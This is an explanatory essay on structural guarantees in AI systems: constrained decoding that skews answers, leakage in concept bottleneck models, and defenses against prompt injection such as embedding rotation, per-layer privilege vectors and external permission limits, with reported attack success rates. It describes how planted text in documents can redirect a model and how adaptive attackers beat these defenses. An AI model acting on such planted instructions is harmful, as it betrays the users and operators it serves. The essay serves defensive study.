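*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that simple methods of restricting a model's tokens push it toward valid but less accurate answers. This happens because the program checks which tokens are allowed but ignores how likely the model is to finish the text that way.

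Suppose a form allows only "low risk" and "high risk", but the model's most likely output is "low confidence in this data". As the first word, "low" has a probability of 0.9 and "high" 0.1. After "low", the word "risk" has a probability of only 0.01, while after "high" it has 0.9. Without the restriction, the model would write "high risk" with probability 0.09 and "low risk" with probability 0.009. With it, the program picks "low" 90% of the time and then has to continue with "risk", so "low risk" appears nine times as often as "high risk", even though it was a tenth as likely without the restriction.

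A grammar controls something meaningful when the form of the output determines what happens next. If it allows only calls to functions that read files, the output cannot contain a call to a delete function, whatever the weights or prompt. This guarantee about the model's actions depends on the software that carries out the calls, because a function with "read" in its name might also change the file.

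### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Grades and speeds come with a meaning attached, but pixels don't. A concept bottleneck model tries to supply one by making the network name what it sees before it decides. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines the model as two parts in sequence:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The encoder $g$ maps an image $x$ to scores $\hat{c}$ for named concepts, such as "red wings" or "curved beak", and the classifier $f$ takes only those scores as input. This architecture guarantees that two images with identical concept scores get the same label. Designers also want the label to depend only on the concepts the scores are named after, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

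Suppose two bird species both have red wings. The encoder can learn to give one species a score of 0.91 for "red wings" and the other 0.97, and the classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.94. Someone who reads the explanation sees "red wings" both times and can't tell why the labels differ. If that person corrects the score to 1, the model assigns the bird to the second species, even if it belongs to the first.

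Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $c$ is the plain yes-or-no value of each concept and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label $y$ in bits. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wings are red leaves one bit of uncertainty. The exact score removes it, so one bit leaks.

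*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the encoder and classifier. Designers can train both together, train the encoder first and then the classifier on its scores, or train the classifier separately on the true concept labels. The classifier can learn to use the extra information in the scores under the first two methods, but not under the third, which never trains it on those scores.

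*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs using two measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is the information that the predictions for two concepts share, minus the information that the true values of those concepts already share. Both would be zero if the predictions contained nothing beyond the named concepts.

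| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design has almost no leakage only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that the concepts explain the decision. The results come from one training run per design, so the order of the other three designs is tentative. Concept embeddings plausibly leak more than single scores, because each embedding is a list of numbers with more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions the same criticism of concept embeddings.

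Leakage is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a leakage measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The stability of the estimates depended on the type of classifier used to compute them.

A hard bottleneck rounds every score to 0 or 1 before the classifier sees it. Both 0.91 and 0.97 become 1, so the classifier can't use the difference between them. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, at most 20 bits can reach the classifier, whatever the weights. But the model can no longer tell the two species apart unless the designer adds a concept that distinguishes them. Some designs avoid this loss of accuracy by giving the classifier a second path from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as another source of leakage. These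 bypasses remove even the guarantee that images with equal concept scores get equal labels.

Even a hard bottleneck limits only the amount of information that passes, not its content. If most birds with webbed feet in the training photographs are on water, the encoder may output "webbed feet" whenever it detects water. The bottleneck moves the problem of meaning from the label to the concepts, which people can at least test separately.

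### Marking which text is data

A language model that summarizes a web page receives the user's request and the page as one stream of tokens. If the page contains a sentence that reads like a request, the model may act on it. Security researchers call attacks of this kind prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can now prevent by sending commands and user text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that current language models enforce no such separation, because they only predict the next token from everything before it. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix and advises readers to be suspicious of products that claim to stop these attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack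 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters and role labels help but do not create a hard security boundary.

However, the program that runs the model usually has information about where each piece of text came from, and several designs pass this information to the network through a separate channel. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by splitting its numbers into pairs and turning each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "delete" then enters the network as one vector in an instruction and as another in a document. The rotation loses no information, and nothing an attacker writes in the document can undo it.

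The tests of ASIDE used six models of 7 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on ordinary instruction examples without any attacks. Each test placed an unrelated request in either the instruction or the data. The separation score is the share of requests that a model ignores in the data, out of those it follows in the instruction. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that used special tokens and a prompt to mark the data.

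Attacks still succeeded, but less often. Averaged over the six models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. A third, which tests whether users can make a model break its rules, showed no improvement. The rotation itself accounts for part of the effect. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted requests ordinary instruction embeddings, the model followed them almost twice as often.

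A mark of privilege added only at the input may fade as the text passes through the layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) therefore adds a trained vector for each privilege level at every layer. This method, called AIR, and two methods that mark only the input each stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Their results differed when an attacker used the model's weights to search for effective text. This table shows the attacker's success rates against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

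| Kind of mark | Trained on correct answers (%) | Trained to prefer correct answers over bad ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Special tokens around the data | 77 | 13 |
| A vector added at the input | 19.9 | 4 |
| A vector added at every layer (AIR) | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The training method matters about as much as the mark. With special tokens, preference training lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 13%, although the attacker's search ran for four times as many steps. Kariyappa and Suh state that their method provides no formal guarantee.

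*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains small added networks that edit its internal values only where the program has marked the text. This raised the separation score of a model with 9 billion weights from 24.3% to 98.8%. The training examples resembled this test, which favors the method, but the success rates of different attacks on other benchmarks also fell sharply, in one case from 12.8% to zero. The model could still read the marked text and quoted all 500 test passages exactly.

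Attackers who adapt to the defense do better. In one test, another model rewrote the planted requests, and 10.8% of them succeeded. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 examples, and on 14% after further training against such attacks. *Heads of Security* (2026), which instead adjusts attention according to the trust level the program assigns to each token, also describes existing defenses as vulnerable to strong adaptive attackers.

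### Why an unforgeable mark is not enough

These designs guarantee by construction that, for any weights and any text, a token the program labels as data reaches the network with the data mark. The network's response to the mark depends on training. In Penman's design, the added networks start with output weights of zero, so at first the mark has no effect. Training doesn't change the architecture, so the architecture can't guarantee that the model ignores requests in the data.

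Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defense inside an ordinary language model can be perfect. By their standard, a perfect defense makes decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, not its wording or encoding. Training covers a finite number of wordings, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat others the same way, so good behavior on the training examples guarantees nothing about the rest. This argument is sound, but they also conclude that any defense must fail for some wording. That doesn't follow, because a model can behave correctly on texts nobody has tried.

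They exempt architectures that enforce separation and name ASIDE as an early example, but their own argument applies to ASIDE too. Although an attacker can't forge ASIDE's mark by writing text, the model still learns how to respond to the mark from a finite number of examples. Some attacks on ASIDE still succeed, which is consistent with this.

Even if a model responded perfectly to the mark, there would still be the question of who assigns it. Zverev and colleagues assume that the system's design fixes each token's role, and they consider only single exchanges. This suits an email program in which every message is data, but it suits a general assistant less well. A user may paste a stranger's email into a request, and the program will then label the email as an instruction. Another user may attach a manual and ask the model to follow its steps, which a mark meaning "never act on this text"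 would forbid.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

David C recommends safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do. One simple rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a model reads email from strangers, the surrounding program gives it no access to the payment function. Then no email can trigger a payment, whatever the model's weights, because no path leads from the email to that function. The causal mask also works by removing a path.

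Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which an external program decides on tool use, as well as networks with separate encoders or hard attention masks. Blocking every path would make the model useless, because a summary has to depend on the email. The guarantee can therefore cover payments but not whether the summary is true, since a misleading email can still distort it.

The permission program also relies on correct information about who wrote the text the model is reading. If an intruder sends emails from a colleague's account, the program gives those emails the colleague's privileges, even though it enforces its rules correctly.
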